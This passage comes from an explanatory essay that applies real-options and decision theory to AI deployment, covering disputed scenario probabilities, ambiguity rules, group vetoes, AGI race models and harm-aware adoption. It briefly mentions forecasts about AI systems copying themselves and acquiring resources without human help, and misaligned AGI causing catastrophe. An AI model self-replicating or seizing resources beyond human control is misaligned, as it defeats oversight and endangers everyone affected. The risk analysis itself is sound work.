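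According to a summary by Ethical Psychology, one important crux was whether AI systems would be able to copy themselves and acquire resources without human help before 2030. The groups' views did not converge. The summary attributes this to different worldviews and expectations about AI's longer-term development, which near-term evidence does little to settle.

Bayes' rule shows how far apart they were. Moving from 0.12% to 20% requires evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The good pilot result had a ratio of 4, so the move would take nearly four independent results of that strength. Consistency also limits how far a warning event can move a sceptic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and gives the event a 10% chance can't raise the estimate above 1.2% if it occurs, because 10% of the revised estimate can't exceed the original 0.12%. A sceptic whose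 estimate would rise well above 1.2% must either consider the event very unlikely or already be underestimating the risk.

The study is small, and its participants were predicting how they would react to evidence that had not yet arrived, so they may change their minds more or less than they expected. Their question was also much harder than the organisation's, because nobody can observe before 2030 whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100. Planners who disagree about the next few years of AI progress will see many of their predictions tested. They can record now what each of them expects from the next two rounds of measurements, including the chance that the test gives no usable answer.

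## Choosing when the probabilities are disputed

An organisation may have to decide on a deployment long before the evidence shows which scenario is unfolding. Suppose it asks two advisers about the AI system. They accept the earlier results of committing (120, 10 and −70 under fast, steady and stalled progress) but disagree about how likely each scenario is. The table gives their probabilities and the value each adviser puts on committing today and on the perfect pilot, which costs 10 and takes a year. Both value rejecting the project at zero.

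| Adviser | Fast | Steady | Stalled | Commit today | Perfect pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 68 | 57.5 |
| Sceptic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −27 | 3.5 |

The optimist would commit today and thinks running the pilot first would be worse by 10.5. The sceptic would run the pilot first and thinks committing today would be worse by 30.5.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to average the advisers' weights. Giving each adviser equal influence produces the weights used earlier (0.35, 0.30 and 0.35), so the pilot is worth 30.5 and committing today is worth 20.5. Averaging the weights gives the same answer as averaging the advisers' values, so the problem with averaging arrival dates doesn't arise here. The exact division of influence matters little, because the pilot stays ahead unless the optimist has more than about 74% of it.

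A more cautious organisation can take the lower of the two advisers' expected values for each plan, then choose the plan for which that value is highest. Here the sceptic gives the lower value for both committing and the pilot, and values the pilot at 3.5.

Under minimax regret, the organisation picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, without giving the scenarios weights. A plan's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any available plan would have given. The pilot brings 98 under fast progress, −1 under steady progress and −10 under stalled progress. The best results in those scenarios are 120, 10 and 0, so the pilot's regrets are 22, 11 and 10.

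The most pessimistic rule compares the plans' results in their worst single scenario.

| Rule | Commit today | Perfect pilot | Reject | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 20.5 | 30.5 | 0 | Pilot |
| Worst expected value over the advisers | −27 | 3.5 | 0 | Pilot |
| Largest regret over the scenarios | 70 | 22 | 120 | Pilot |
| Worst single scenario | −70 | −10 | 0 | Reject |

The last rule is of little use for staged decisions. A first stage nearly always costs money, and in some scenario that money is wasted, so an organisation that followed the rule would almost never start anything. It would reject the pilot even if both advisers put the chance of stalled progress at one in a million.

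### When a pilot is a poor compromise

The other three rules agree because the pilot is perfectly reliable. The optimist expects it to lead to deployment and the sceptic expects it to prevent a loss, but each can be sure that the organisation will make the right decision if the other is right.

The imperfect pilot instead gives the right result 80% of the time under fast or stalled progress. The optimist would want to commit even after a bad result, because the project would still be worth about 29 on average. The pilot would only add cost and delay, so the optimist wants to commit today. The sceptic would commit after a good result, but thinks a good result has a 35% chance and would then expect to gain only 7.7. That doesn't cover the pilot's cost, so the sceptic values the pilot at −7.6 and wants to reject the project.

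The rules now disagree too. The figures below assume that the organisation commits after a good result and stops after a bad one.

| Rule | Commit today | Imperfect pilot | Reject | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 20.5 | 17.2 | 0 | Commit |
| Worst expected value over the advisers | −27 | −7.6 | 0 | Reject |
| Largest regret over the scenarios | 70 | 43.6 | 120 | Pilot |
| Worst single scenario | −70 | −22.6 | 0 | Reject |

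The sceptic would prefer the pilot to rejection only if it were right about 96% of the time under fast or stalled progress. Averaging the weights favours the pilot if it is right more than 86% of the time. Below these levels, the organisation delays for a year and learns too little to satisfy either side. Managers may still propose a staged plan only because it looks like a compromise between people who want to go ahead and people who want to stop.

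Minimax regret still selects the pilot, and would do so even if the pilot were right only 56% of the time, which is little better than guessing. The pilot's information has little to do with this, because a plan can look good under this rule merely by sometimes committing and sometimes not. Suppose the organisation skipped the pilot and tossed a weighted coin instead, committing with a probability of 63%. Its largest expected regret would be 44.2, almost the same as the imperfect pilot's 43.6.

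### Where the rules come from

The case for treating ambiguity differently from ordinary risk rests largely on an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) uses to motivate its model. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people offered a bet on red prefer to draw from the first urn, and they usually prefer it for a bet on black too. No single probability can explain both choices, since red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn.

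In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a theory that allows such choices. The decision-maker has a set Δ of probability distributions, called multiple priors, and values a plan f at

min over q in Δ of E_q[u(f)],

where u measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. If Δ contains only the two advisers' weights and u is money, this is the rule of the worst expected value.

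Its main weakness is that the most extreme member of the set determines the result. If a third adviser put weights of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 on fast, steady and stalled progress, the perfect pilot's worst expected value would fall from 3.5 to about −2.4, and the organisation would reject the project. Averaging all three advisers' weights would still favour the pilot, with an expected value of about 19.6. *Robust Investment Decisions and The Value of Waiting to Invest* makes a related point about option models that apply this rule by replacing the estimated growth rate with the worst one allowed and otherwise proceeding as usual. The results of these models depend only on the range of growth rates allowed, so they are largely determined by the analyst who chooses that range.

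Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a smooth model of ambiguity in 2005. It gives every adviser some influence but penalises plans on which the advisers' values are far apart. One version uses the formula for the certainty equivalent given earlier, applied to the advisers' expected values V instead of to the outcomes:

−θ × ln(average of exp(−V/θ)).

A large θ gives nearly the same result as averaging the weights, and a θ close to zero gives nearly the worst expected value. With a θ of 50 and equal influence, committing today is worth 0.7 and the perfect pilot 23.5. The imperfect pilot is worth 11.3, so this rule selects it even though neither adviser ranks it first. It does so for any θ between about 11 and 245, because the imperfect pilot is both advisers' second choice and they disagree about it less than about committing. Choosing θ is difficult because an organisation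 can't look it up. Critics may also ask why an organisation that is willing to give the advisers weights shouldn't simply average their opinions.

Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that a rejected offer can change the choice among the remaining options. Suppose a supplier offers a larger system, today only, that would gain 240 under fast progress, lose 40 under steady progress and lose 200 under stalled progress. Its largest regret is 200, so the organisation turns it down. But the offer raises the best possible result under fast progress from 120 to 240. The largest regret is now 142 for the perfect pilot and 120 for committing to the original system, so under this rule the organisation should commit instead of running the pilot, even though the offer gives no information about the project.

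Averaging avoids both problems, but the result doesn't show how much the advisers disagree. An average of 20.5 could come from two advisers who both say 20.5 or from two who say 68 and −27. Averaging also gives the advisers equal weight, whatever their records, unless the organisation chooses different weights.

### Whether ambiguity delays a decision

Ambiguity lowers an option's value for a decision-maker who plans for the worst, while ordinary risk usually raises it. How ambiguity affects timing depends on what is ambiguous.

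In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (2002; journal version 2007), Nishimura and Ozaki found that ambiguity, which economists often call Knightian uncertainty, encourages waiting. Their two-period example of a firm with a patent has the same structure as the widget factory. If the widget price rises with probability p, building today is worth 2,000p − 400 and waiting a year is worth about 1,545p. At even odds, these formulas give the earlier values of $600 and $773. If the firm thinks p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and plans for the worst case, 0.4, the values fall to $400 and $618, but the advantage of waiting grows from $173 to $218. The advantage grows because a firm that waits avoids the loss it would bear if it built today and the price fell.

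In their continuous-time model, the firm doubts its estimate of how fast profits will grow. It plans as though they will grow at μ − κσ, where μ is the estimated growth rate, σ is the volatility, and κ measures the firm's doubt. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, μ is 4%, σ is 20% and κ is 0.1. The firm plans for growth of 2%, and the annual profit at which it builds rises from about 13.6% to 14.5% of the factory's cost.

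Miao and Wang (2011) show that ambiguity can also make an investor act sooner. In their example, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of the next two periods, and a gain one period later counts for a fifth as much. If the value has risen once, to 150, investing gains 5. Waiting gains 80 if the value rises again, which at even odds is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. An investor who fears that the chance of a rise may be as low as a quarter values waiting at only 4, and invests.

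The two results are compatible. In Miao and Wang's example, the investor receives the project's full value on investing, so only waiting involves ambiguity. In the patent example, the profits come after the firm has built the factory, so investing exposes it to more ambiguity than waiting does. When both choices involve ambiguity, the effect on timing depends on whether investing or waiting loses more value. An investor who becomes completely unsure of the probabilities puts no value on waiting for a better opportunity and applies the ordinary NPV rule. If later profits are also ambiguous, the investor uses their worst case to calculate the NPV.

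They find the same pattern for a firm considering closing. It closes sooner when it is unsure about the value of staying in business, and later when it is unsure what it would get by closing.

The same distinction applies to an organisation waiting for a better version of its AI system. Planners who gave equal weight to mean delays of 2 and 30 years were right to wait for up to 5.5 years. Planners who judged waiting by its lowest expected value, 12.5, would instead adopt today's version for a gain of 20. If they also thought today's version might gain them only 10, they would wait, because 12.5 is more than 10.

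There is some evidence that people respond to ambiguity in this way. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found that executives held options longer when share prices were more volatile but were more likely to exercise early when ambiguity was higher. Miao and Wang's model predicts early exercise here because an executive can often sell the shares soon afterward, which ends the uncertainty. Firms that build factories or install AI systems can rarely end the uncertainty so easily.

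### Regret when planners can learn

Minimax regret normally compares plans fixed at the start. Without the pilot, it would favour committing, which has a largest regret of 70, over rejecting, which has a largest regret of 120. The perfect pilot reduces the largest regret to 22 because the organisation can respond to what it learns.

Flood planners face the same issue when they choose the height of a dike. *A Minimax Regret Analysis of Flood Risk Management Strategies Under Climate Change* (van der Pol, Gabbert and colleagues, 2017) adds learning scenarios to regret analysis. These scenarios describe how information about sea levels or river flows might develop. Planners may change their investments when the information arrives, which affects what they should build today. In the paper's simplified model of dike height and building on the floodplain, the adaptive solutions were more robust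 than those of a conventional regret analysis.

In an invented example, a low dike costs 10 and a high one costs 30. Raising the low dike later costs 25. If the sea rises, flooding causes damage of 12 before the work is finished if the warning comes late, and 60 if no warning comes. The table gives the total cost of each plan, with its regret in brackets.

| Plan | Sea stays low | Sea rises, early warning | Sea rises, late warning | Sea rises, no warning |
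|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dike, raised after a warning | 10 (0) | 35 (5) | 47 (17) | 70 (40) |
| High dike today | 30 (20) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |

A conventional analysis leaves out warnings and favours the high dike, because its largest regret is 20, compared with 40 for the low dike. If the planners are sure of at least a late warning, the low dike is better, with a largest regret of 17. If there might be no warning, the high dike is better again. Planners who rely on this method should therefore examine how their signposts could fail. For the AI system, one such failure would be a test suite that is too easy to measure the best models.

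The prospect of learning may affect the first investment less than the value of the information suggests. *Optimal dike investments under uncertainty and learning* (2014) uses expected costs instead of regret, and assumes that full information about rising water levels arrives all at once at an unknown date. In the paper's model, this information can be very valuable, and planners build smaller additions while they wait for it. But the prospect of learning changes the initial investment much less than uncertainty about the water levels does.

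### Groups that disagree

A group that averages its members' beliefs may not keep to its plan. Suppose the organisation has to run a pilot that is right only 70% of the time under fast or stalled progress. With the averaged weights, committing after a bad result would lose 6.1, so the group plans to stop if it gets one. When the bad result arrives, the optimist's revised value for committing is 45.5 and the sceptic's is −40.5. The average is 2.5, so the group commits.

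The reversal comes from how the advisers' opinions are combined, not from a change in the facts or bad reasoning. The sceptic had given a bad result a 60% chance and the optimist had given it 40%, so the bad result is some evidence that the sceptic was right. Revising the averaged weights accounts for this by raising the sceptic's influence to 60%, but averaging the advisers' revised opinions equally does not. The organisation can avoid the reversal by calculating in advance what it will do after each result and keeping to that decision.

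This is a simple case of what Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2017) call dynamic inconsistency in *Ambiguity and the Corporation*. They model a group that uses fixed weights to combine its members' beliefs, both when it decides whether to invest and when it decides, after receiving news, whether to continue. They show that the group may decline to invest even if every member thinks investing is best. Members who expect to lose the later argument oppose the project at the start.

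For example, suppose a supplier pays for the imperfect pilot, so its only drawback is a year's delay. Both advisers must approve the pilot, and deployment then goes ahead unless both agree to stop. The sceptic values the pilot at 2.4 if a bad result ends the project. But the optimist would want to continue after a bad result, so deployment would go ahead whatever the result, and the sceptic values that at −24.3. The sceptic therefore vetoes the pilot, and both advisers get nothing. A binding agreement to stop after a bad result would be worth 51.9 to the optimist and 2.4 to the sceptic.

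Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2019), in *Belief Polarization and Investment*, find the same problem in a model without learning, where a pessimist and an optimist vote on whether to invest and, later, whether to abandon the project. Suppose a project costs 110, currently earns 3 a year and can be scrapped for 100. The interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 30%. The pessimist expects earnings to grow by 1% a year and the optimist expects 3%. By the paper's formulas, the pessimist would scrap the project when earnings fall to about 1.7, and the optimist at about 0.95. Since both must agree to scrap it, the project continues until earnings reach the optimist's threshold.

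| Who decides when to scrap the project | Value to the pessimist | Value to the optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 113 | 159 |
| Optimist | 108 | 169 |

The pessimist would pay 110 for the project only if given control over ending it. Giving the pessimist that control costs the optimist about 10 compared with the optimist's ideal, but the project goes ahead and both members gain. The earlier list of triggers let a duty safety officer suspend access without a meeting. Judging by the model, such an arrangement can make cautious colleagues more willing to approve a release.

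In the 2019 model, an odd number of voters and a simple majority solve the problem, because the member with the middle opinion decides both votes. But in that model the group has only one chance to invest. Garlappi, Giammarino and Lazrak (2022), in *Group-Managed Real Options*, also let the group choose when to invest, and find that no middle member then represents the group. Groups of any size may invest late or reject projects that a majority of members would have accepted alone, and more polarised beliefs make this worse. An organisation therefore can't rely on adding a third adviser to break the tie.

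Members can sometimes resolve the conflict by trading. If they can buy each other's shares, the member with the highest valuation takes over the firm and invests, but this can lead to overinvestment. The 2017 paper also shows that a group can sell outsiders a security that changes what members receive in different outcomes, so that the members agree on the later decision. An internal committee has fewer ways to make such trades.

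The evidence from real companies is less direct. In *Shareholder-manager disagreement and corporate investment*, Thakor and Whited found that companies invested less when a proxy for disagreement was higher, after controlling for Tobin's q (a firm's market value relative to the cost of its assets). This fits the theory, but the disagreement was between shareholders and managers, not among voters on the same committee.

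### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A unanimous vote for a pilot may not be a good reason to run it. Philippe Mongin used the term spurious unanimity for cases in which people prefer the same action because they hold beliefs that can't all be true. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each expects to win.

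Something similar can happen in an organisation. Suppose the head of operations wants the AI system, and would gain 10 if a pilot led to deployment but lose 10 if it ended the project. A staff representative wants to keep the old way of working, and has the opposite gains and losses. Like the optimist, the head of operations believes a perfect pilot has a 90% chance of leading to deployment, and so expects to gain 8. Like the sceptic, the representative believes the chance is 40%, and so expects to gain 2. Both vote for the pilot, but if they agreed on the probability, whatever it was, at least one of them would have no reason to support it.

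*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases. A group should treat a plan as a clear improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single belief could justify that preference for all of them. The vote above fails this test, but the two advisers' preference for the perfect pilot over rejection passes, because they want the same thing for the organisation and either adviser's weights would justify the pilot for both.

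Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restrict unanimity in another way, requiring a group to follow a unanimous preference only when that preference depends on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They show that the group's probabilities and its valuation of outcomes must then each be a weighted average of its members'. This is the most formal argument for the averaging rule.

Agreement about probabilities can also be misleading. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses a problem called complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each has different private information. Suppose two engineers start with even odds that a deployment will work. Each has privately seen the result of one independent test, which multiplies those odds by 4, so each now puts the chance at 80%. If the deployment is worthwhile only above 90%, both vote against it. Had they shared their results,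 they would have put the chance at about 94% and voted in favour. An organisation should ask its advisers for their evidence before averaging their conclusions.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that using a set of probabilities instead of a single one doesn't prevent spurious agreement. People with different tastes can still agree spuriously when they all accept the same set, because each can rely on a different probability in it.

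### Whether scenarios should have probabilities at all

Many scenario planners would object to assigning probabilities to scenarios at all. Chermack and colleagues describe scenario planning as a way to manage uncertainty "without trying to predict the future", and adding probabilities can turn scenarios into predictions. Managers who hear that a scenario has a weight of 60% may plan for it and forget the others. The numbers can also look more reliable than they are.

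Another objection to weighting scenarios is that a detailed story about the next ten years is almost certain to be wrong in some detail, so its probability is close to zero. The probabilities of three such stories can't add up to 1. Weights make sense only if each scenario stands for a range of futures and the ranges together cover everything that might happen. In the AI example, "fast progress" has to mean every future in which full deployment is worth roughly 220, for whatever reason.

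An organisation that leaves out the probabilities still has to choose, and its choice will be sensible under some probabilities and foolish under others. Suppose everyone accepts a 30% chance of steady progress. Committing today is then better than the perfect pilot only if the chance of stalled progress is below about 23%, and rejecting the project is better than the pilot only if the chance of fast progress is below about 7%. Managers who commit today while refusing to discuss probabilities are acting as though they believed the chance of stalled progress was below about 23%.

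Leaving out the weights also gives more power to the people who write the scenarios. Under minimax regret, adding a scenario in which deployment gains more than 600 would make committing today better than the perfect pilot, however unlikely that scenario was. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies. The reports used widely different temperature projections and mostly gave little detail about their assumptions, which Wade and others warn leaves room for companies to choose the futures that suit them. Requiring companies to publish weights wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it harder for them to present a convenient future as the normal one.

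The objections are strongest while planners are still looking for options, because a low weight could make them dismiss a scenario before they have worked out how to prepare for it. The reply is more persuasive once they have to spend money. Planners can reasonably write the scenarios without weights, list the options, and then calculate the probabilities at which the best choice changes. The advisers then only have to agree whether the probability of stalled progress is above or below 23%. An optimist who raised their estimate from 10% to 25% would join the sceptic in asking for the perfect pilot.

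## Rivals and harm to others

The analysis so far has assumed that the organisation is free to choose when to act and that only its own gains and losses count. But a rival may deploy first, which makes waiting less valuable to the organisation. A failed deployment may also harm people who had no say in it, in which case waiting can be worth more to society than to the organisation.

### How a rival shrinks the value of waiting

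Suppose there is a probability p that a rival deploys during the year of the perfect pilot and leaves the organisation with nothing to gain from committing. The staged value then falls from 30.5 to (1 − p) × 40.5 − 10. Committing today is still worth 20.5, so the pilot is the better plan only if p is below about 25%.

The rival faces the same choice, so each side must consider what the other will do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, credits Weeds (2002) and Huisman and Kort (2003) with setting out the conflict between waiting for information and acting before a rival does. The usual method is to start with the follower, the firm that invests second, and work backward to the leader.

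Take the earlier firm with a cost of 100 and a trigger of 200, and give an equal rival the same opportunity. A project is worth V to a firm that has the market to itself and V/2 once both have invested. The follower has nobody left to beat, so it can wait until its half is worth 200, which means V is 400. The leader has the market to itself until then. With the earlier rates and volatility, their positions while V is below 400 are worth

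follower: V²/1,600

leader: V − V²/800 − 100.

Leading and following are worth the same when V is about 133. Above that level each firm would rather lead, so if one planned to wait for 200, its rival would invest first. Competition therefore brings the first investment forward to 133. At that point each firm's position is worth about 11, whereas a firm with the sole right to invest would hold an option worth 44. If the follower got nothing, the trigger would fall to 100 and the value of waiting would disappear.

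According to Tan, Weeds found that with enough volatility and technological risk, rival firms may both delay, like marathon runners who pace each other and put off the sprint. The widget factory shows how this can happen. It is worth $600 if the firm builds today and $773 if it waits a year. Suppose two firms can each build one, and that being first adds $100 while being second subtracts $300.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds today |
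|---|---|---|
| Build today | $700 | $600 |
| Wait a year | $773 | $473 |

Each firm should do what it expects its rival to do, so it is stable for both to wait or for both to build, although each firm is $173 better off if both wait. If the head start were worth $250, building today would be better whatever the rival did. Mutual waiting is more stable when prices are more volatile. If next year's price were going to be $400 or nothing, waiting would be worth $1,273, and a firm that expected its rival to wait would build today only if the head start were worth more than $673.

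### A race with a shared catastrophe

Tan applies the leader-follower comparison to two players, which could be states or companies, racing to deploy AGI. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a misaligned AGI, one whose objectives conflict with human welfare, would ruin both players. Let V be the value of an aligned AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are

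leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because the follower suffers from the leader's mistake as much as the leader does. It drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds the preemption threshold,

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

which doesn't depend on D at all. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only above what Tan calls the survival threshold,

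[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

A social planner, who adds up both players' payoffs, would set a third threshold at [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. The table uses the invented values I = 10, π = 0.8 and S = 0.

| Threshold for V | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Planner | 62.5 | 512.5 |

If D is 100 and V is 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20. A player who is certain that the rival is about to deploy will choose to lose 10. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, since a larger catastrophe raises the survival threshold and leaves the preemption threshold where it was. When the follower gets a share, the region exists only if D exceeds IS/[(1 − 2S)(1 − π)]. (Tan prints a different condition, but this one follows from his two thresholds.)

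Although Tan places the model in the real options tradition, it does not include the value of waiting, which he leaves to later research. Neither threshold depends on volatility, and the survival threshold is the point where NPV reaches zero. As support for the model, he notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of catastrophe. This is weak evidence, because governments that thought the warnings exaggerated would have sped up too.

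### When the size of the catastrophe matters again

The cancellation requires that a player who holds back faces exactly the same risk as one who deploys. That happens only if the rival is certain to deploy an equally safe system immediately.

Suppose instead that, if the player holds back, the rival deploys with probability q, and otherwise nobody deploys and nobody gains or loses. With S at zero, the player should deploy only if V exceeds

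[I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D] / π.

This threshold equals the preemption threshold when q is 1 and the survival threshold when q is 0. With q at 90%, it is 15 if D is 100 and 37.5 if D is 1,000. Tan describes D as potentially unbounded. If D is that large, even a small chance that restraint would prevent the deployment justifies holding back.

More time for research can raise the threshold for leading in the same way. In Tan's model, safety improves with the time τ spent on research, according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), but he compares leading and following at the same date. With λ at 0.5 a year, π reaches 0.8 after 3.2 years and 0.9 after 4.6. If the rival would use those extra 1.4 years when the player held back, the follower's risk of catastrophe would be 10% instead of 20%. Ignoring discounting, the threshold for leading would then rise to 25 if D is 100 and to 137.5 if D is 1,000.

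Two of Tan's variations confirm that the result depends on equal risks. In a nuclear standoff, he writes, a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking first. In the other, a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. A larger D then lowers the threshold, because deploying first seems to prevent a worse disaster. If the player puts its own chance of alignment at 0.80 and the rival's at 0.75, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when D is 100. The player most worried about catastrophe is then the most eager to deploy. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

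According to Tan, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation reach a more hopeful result. They model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. When the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage, the game changes and mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual restraint can also be stable under Tan's payoffs. The next table keeps D at 100 and gives each player an even chance of leading if both rush to deploy.

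| | V = 25 | V = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 each | 0 each |
| One deploys | Leader −10, follower −20 | Leader 10, follower −20 |
| Both rush to deploy | −15 each on average | −5 each on average |

At a value of 50, a player does better by deploying, regardless of what it expects the other to do. At 25, which is inside the suicide region, a player who trusts the other to hold back should hold back too. The same is true throughout the region between Tan's thresholds, so a larger D widens both the range in which restraint could last and the range in which distrust leads to disaster.

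Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating. They therefore disagree about what each player expects the other to do, which can't be settled mathematically. Monitoring could change those expectations. Tan thinks that inspections showing a rival to be years behind would remove the pressure to rush, but that news of a rival close to deployment could start a rush to deploy. He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would raise only the players' estimates of D. It could slow the race, however, if it persuaded each player that the other had become more cautious.

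### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One of his remedies is private liability. Before deploying, a developer would deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out of the comparison between leading and following. If the leader stands to lose 2D whenever the system is misaligned, the preemption threshold rises to the planner's level. In the example, the liability is 200 and the threshold is 62.5.

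Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and recommends smaller sums as a partial deterrent. The problem may be less severe than he suggests. His formula assumes the leader loses the deposit only if the system proves misaligned, which has a probability of 20% here, but under the arrangement he describes, the leader loses it for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of 40 has the same expected cost as a 20% chance of losing 200.

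His other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, an agreement to share exceptionally large profits from AI. The preemption threshold reaches the planner's level when the follower's share is

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

or 40% in the example. If the players shared equally, neither would want to pay the cost of leading. But Tan assumes that the winner will gain economic and military dominance, and the loser would then have no means of collecting its share. Money deposited in advance is easier to enforce, though Tan accepts that a player might willingly forfeit it in exchange for dominance.

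### Patches, pivots and silence

In these models a developer deploys once. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a developer that keeps releasing updates and also decides how much the public learns between them. The developer privately observes a fluctuating measure of its technical position and reputation. It can make a patch, such as a small adjustment to a model, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse. The developer patches when the measure falls to a lower trigger and pivots when it rises to an upper one, and each action moves the measure to its own target level.

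Outsiders see only the noisy test results the developer publishes. A buyer adopts the product once these results have raised public confidence enough. Buhai shows that, if controlling the rate of publication costs the developer little, it does best to announce a short silence when it is close to a decision and then make the release.

He derives three predictions:

- Before a major release, developers publish fewer results and the results vary less. Both then jump at the release.
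- Published performance settles at two distinct levels, one after patches and one after pivots, instead of rising smoothly.
- A developer's debt doesn't affect when it patches, because a new owner could easily reverse a patch. Debt can distort the timing of pivots, but the loss can't exceed the cost of reversing the least reversible change after a takeover.

Buhai proposes testing these predictions with release notes, evaluation reports and security advisories, but reports no test results. The first prediction would be the easiest to check and the least informative, because a developer would also publish less if its staff were busy with a launch or if it wanted to surprise a competitor. Two levels of performance, or debt that affected pivots but not patches, would be harder to explain in other ways.

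In the model, buyers also know when the developer has stopped publishing, so they infer nothing from the silence. An unannounced silence might alarm them. If the first prediction is right, outsiders get the least new evidence just before the releases that are hardest to reverse. A regulator or customer who relies on a developer's own reports as signposts would need another source of measurements for that period.

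### Private and social value of waiting

An organisation that ignores harm to outsiders will undervalue a pilot that could reveal it. Suppose full deployment has a 20% chance of causing 60 of damage to outsiders, whatever the pace of progress, and the perfect pilot would show whether that damage will occur. Committing today is still worth 20.5 to the organisation but only 8.5 to society. If the organisation counts the damage when it decides what to do after the pilot, the staged plan is worth 26.2 to society. The pilot's advantage is then 17.7 for society, compared with 10 for the organisation. If the pilot cost 25, the organisation would skip it, although society would gain from it.

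Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study this problem for a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it happens, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Time without a disaster is good news, so the planner's probability μ that one will ever occur falls as

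dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the arrival rate of the disaster if there is going to be one.

Let Q be the old technology's quality divided by the new one's. The discount rate is ρ, the two growth rates are g_old and g_new, and η is the probability that a sector can't switch back. If the new technology is equally useful in every sector, the planner should adopt it wherever the damage, measured as a multiple of what the technology would produce there, is below

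1 + (ρ − g_new) × [(1 − Q)/(μλη) − Q/(ρ − g_old)].

Suppose the new technology is twice as good as the old one, which isn't improving. The discount rate is 5%, λ is 0.1 a year, and μ and η both start at 50%. Potential damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to three times the technology's output. After eleven years without a disaster, μ falls to 25%.

| Growth of the new technology | Sectors adopting today | Sectors adopting after 11 years without a disaster |
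|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 15% | 60% |
| 4% a year | 5% | 24% |

The planner starts with the least dangerous sectors and adds others as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the planner adopts a faster-growing technology more slowly, for two reasons. They assume that harm grows with the technology's capability, so a disaster does more damage when the technology is growing faster. A short delay also matters less, because most of the benefits lie further in the future. The result holds only if damages are large, and over short periods faster growth can speed adoption instead, because the new technology also pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

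Private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a technology too quickly, and may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. In their model, separate taxes for each sector could correct both problems. If a government can't tailor the taxes, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

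### Learning from use or from time

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors adopt. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use. In Fisher and Hanemann's terms, learning is independent in the first model and dependent in the second.

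Gans's model has two periods. Adopting AI fully brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also causes damage d, which is larger than b. The planner gives harm a probability μ and discounts the second period by δ. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt either fully or not at all. Full adoption is worth

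b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

because the planner stops if harm appears and otherwise continues with confidence. This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's review draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which his own payoffs don't support.)

With b at 1, d at 3 and δ at 0.9, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 33%. The prospect of learning raises the limit to about 49%. At 45%, a planner who can learn expects to lose 0.35 in the first period but gain about 0.50 in the second.

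The next table uses Gans's payoffs under different assumptions. In the last column, the planner learns for certain after one period even if nobody adopts, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's view.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from time, irreversible |
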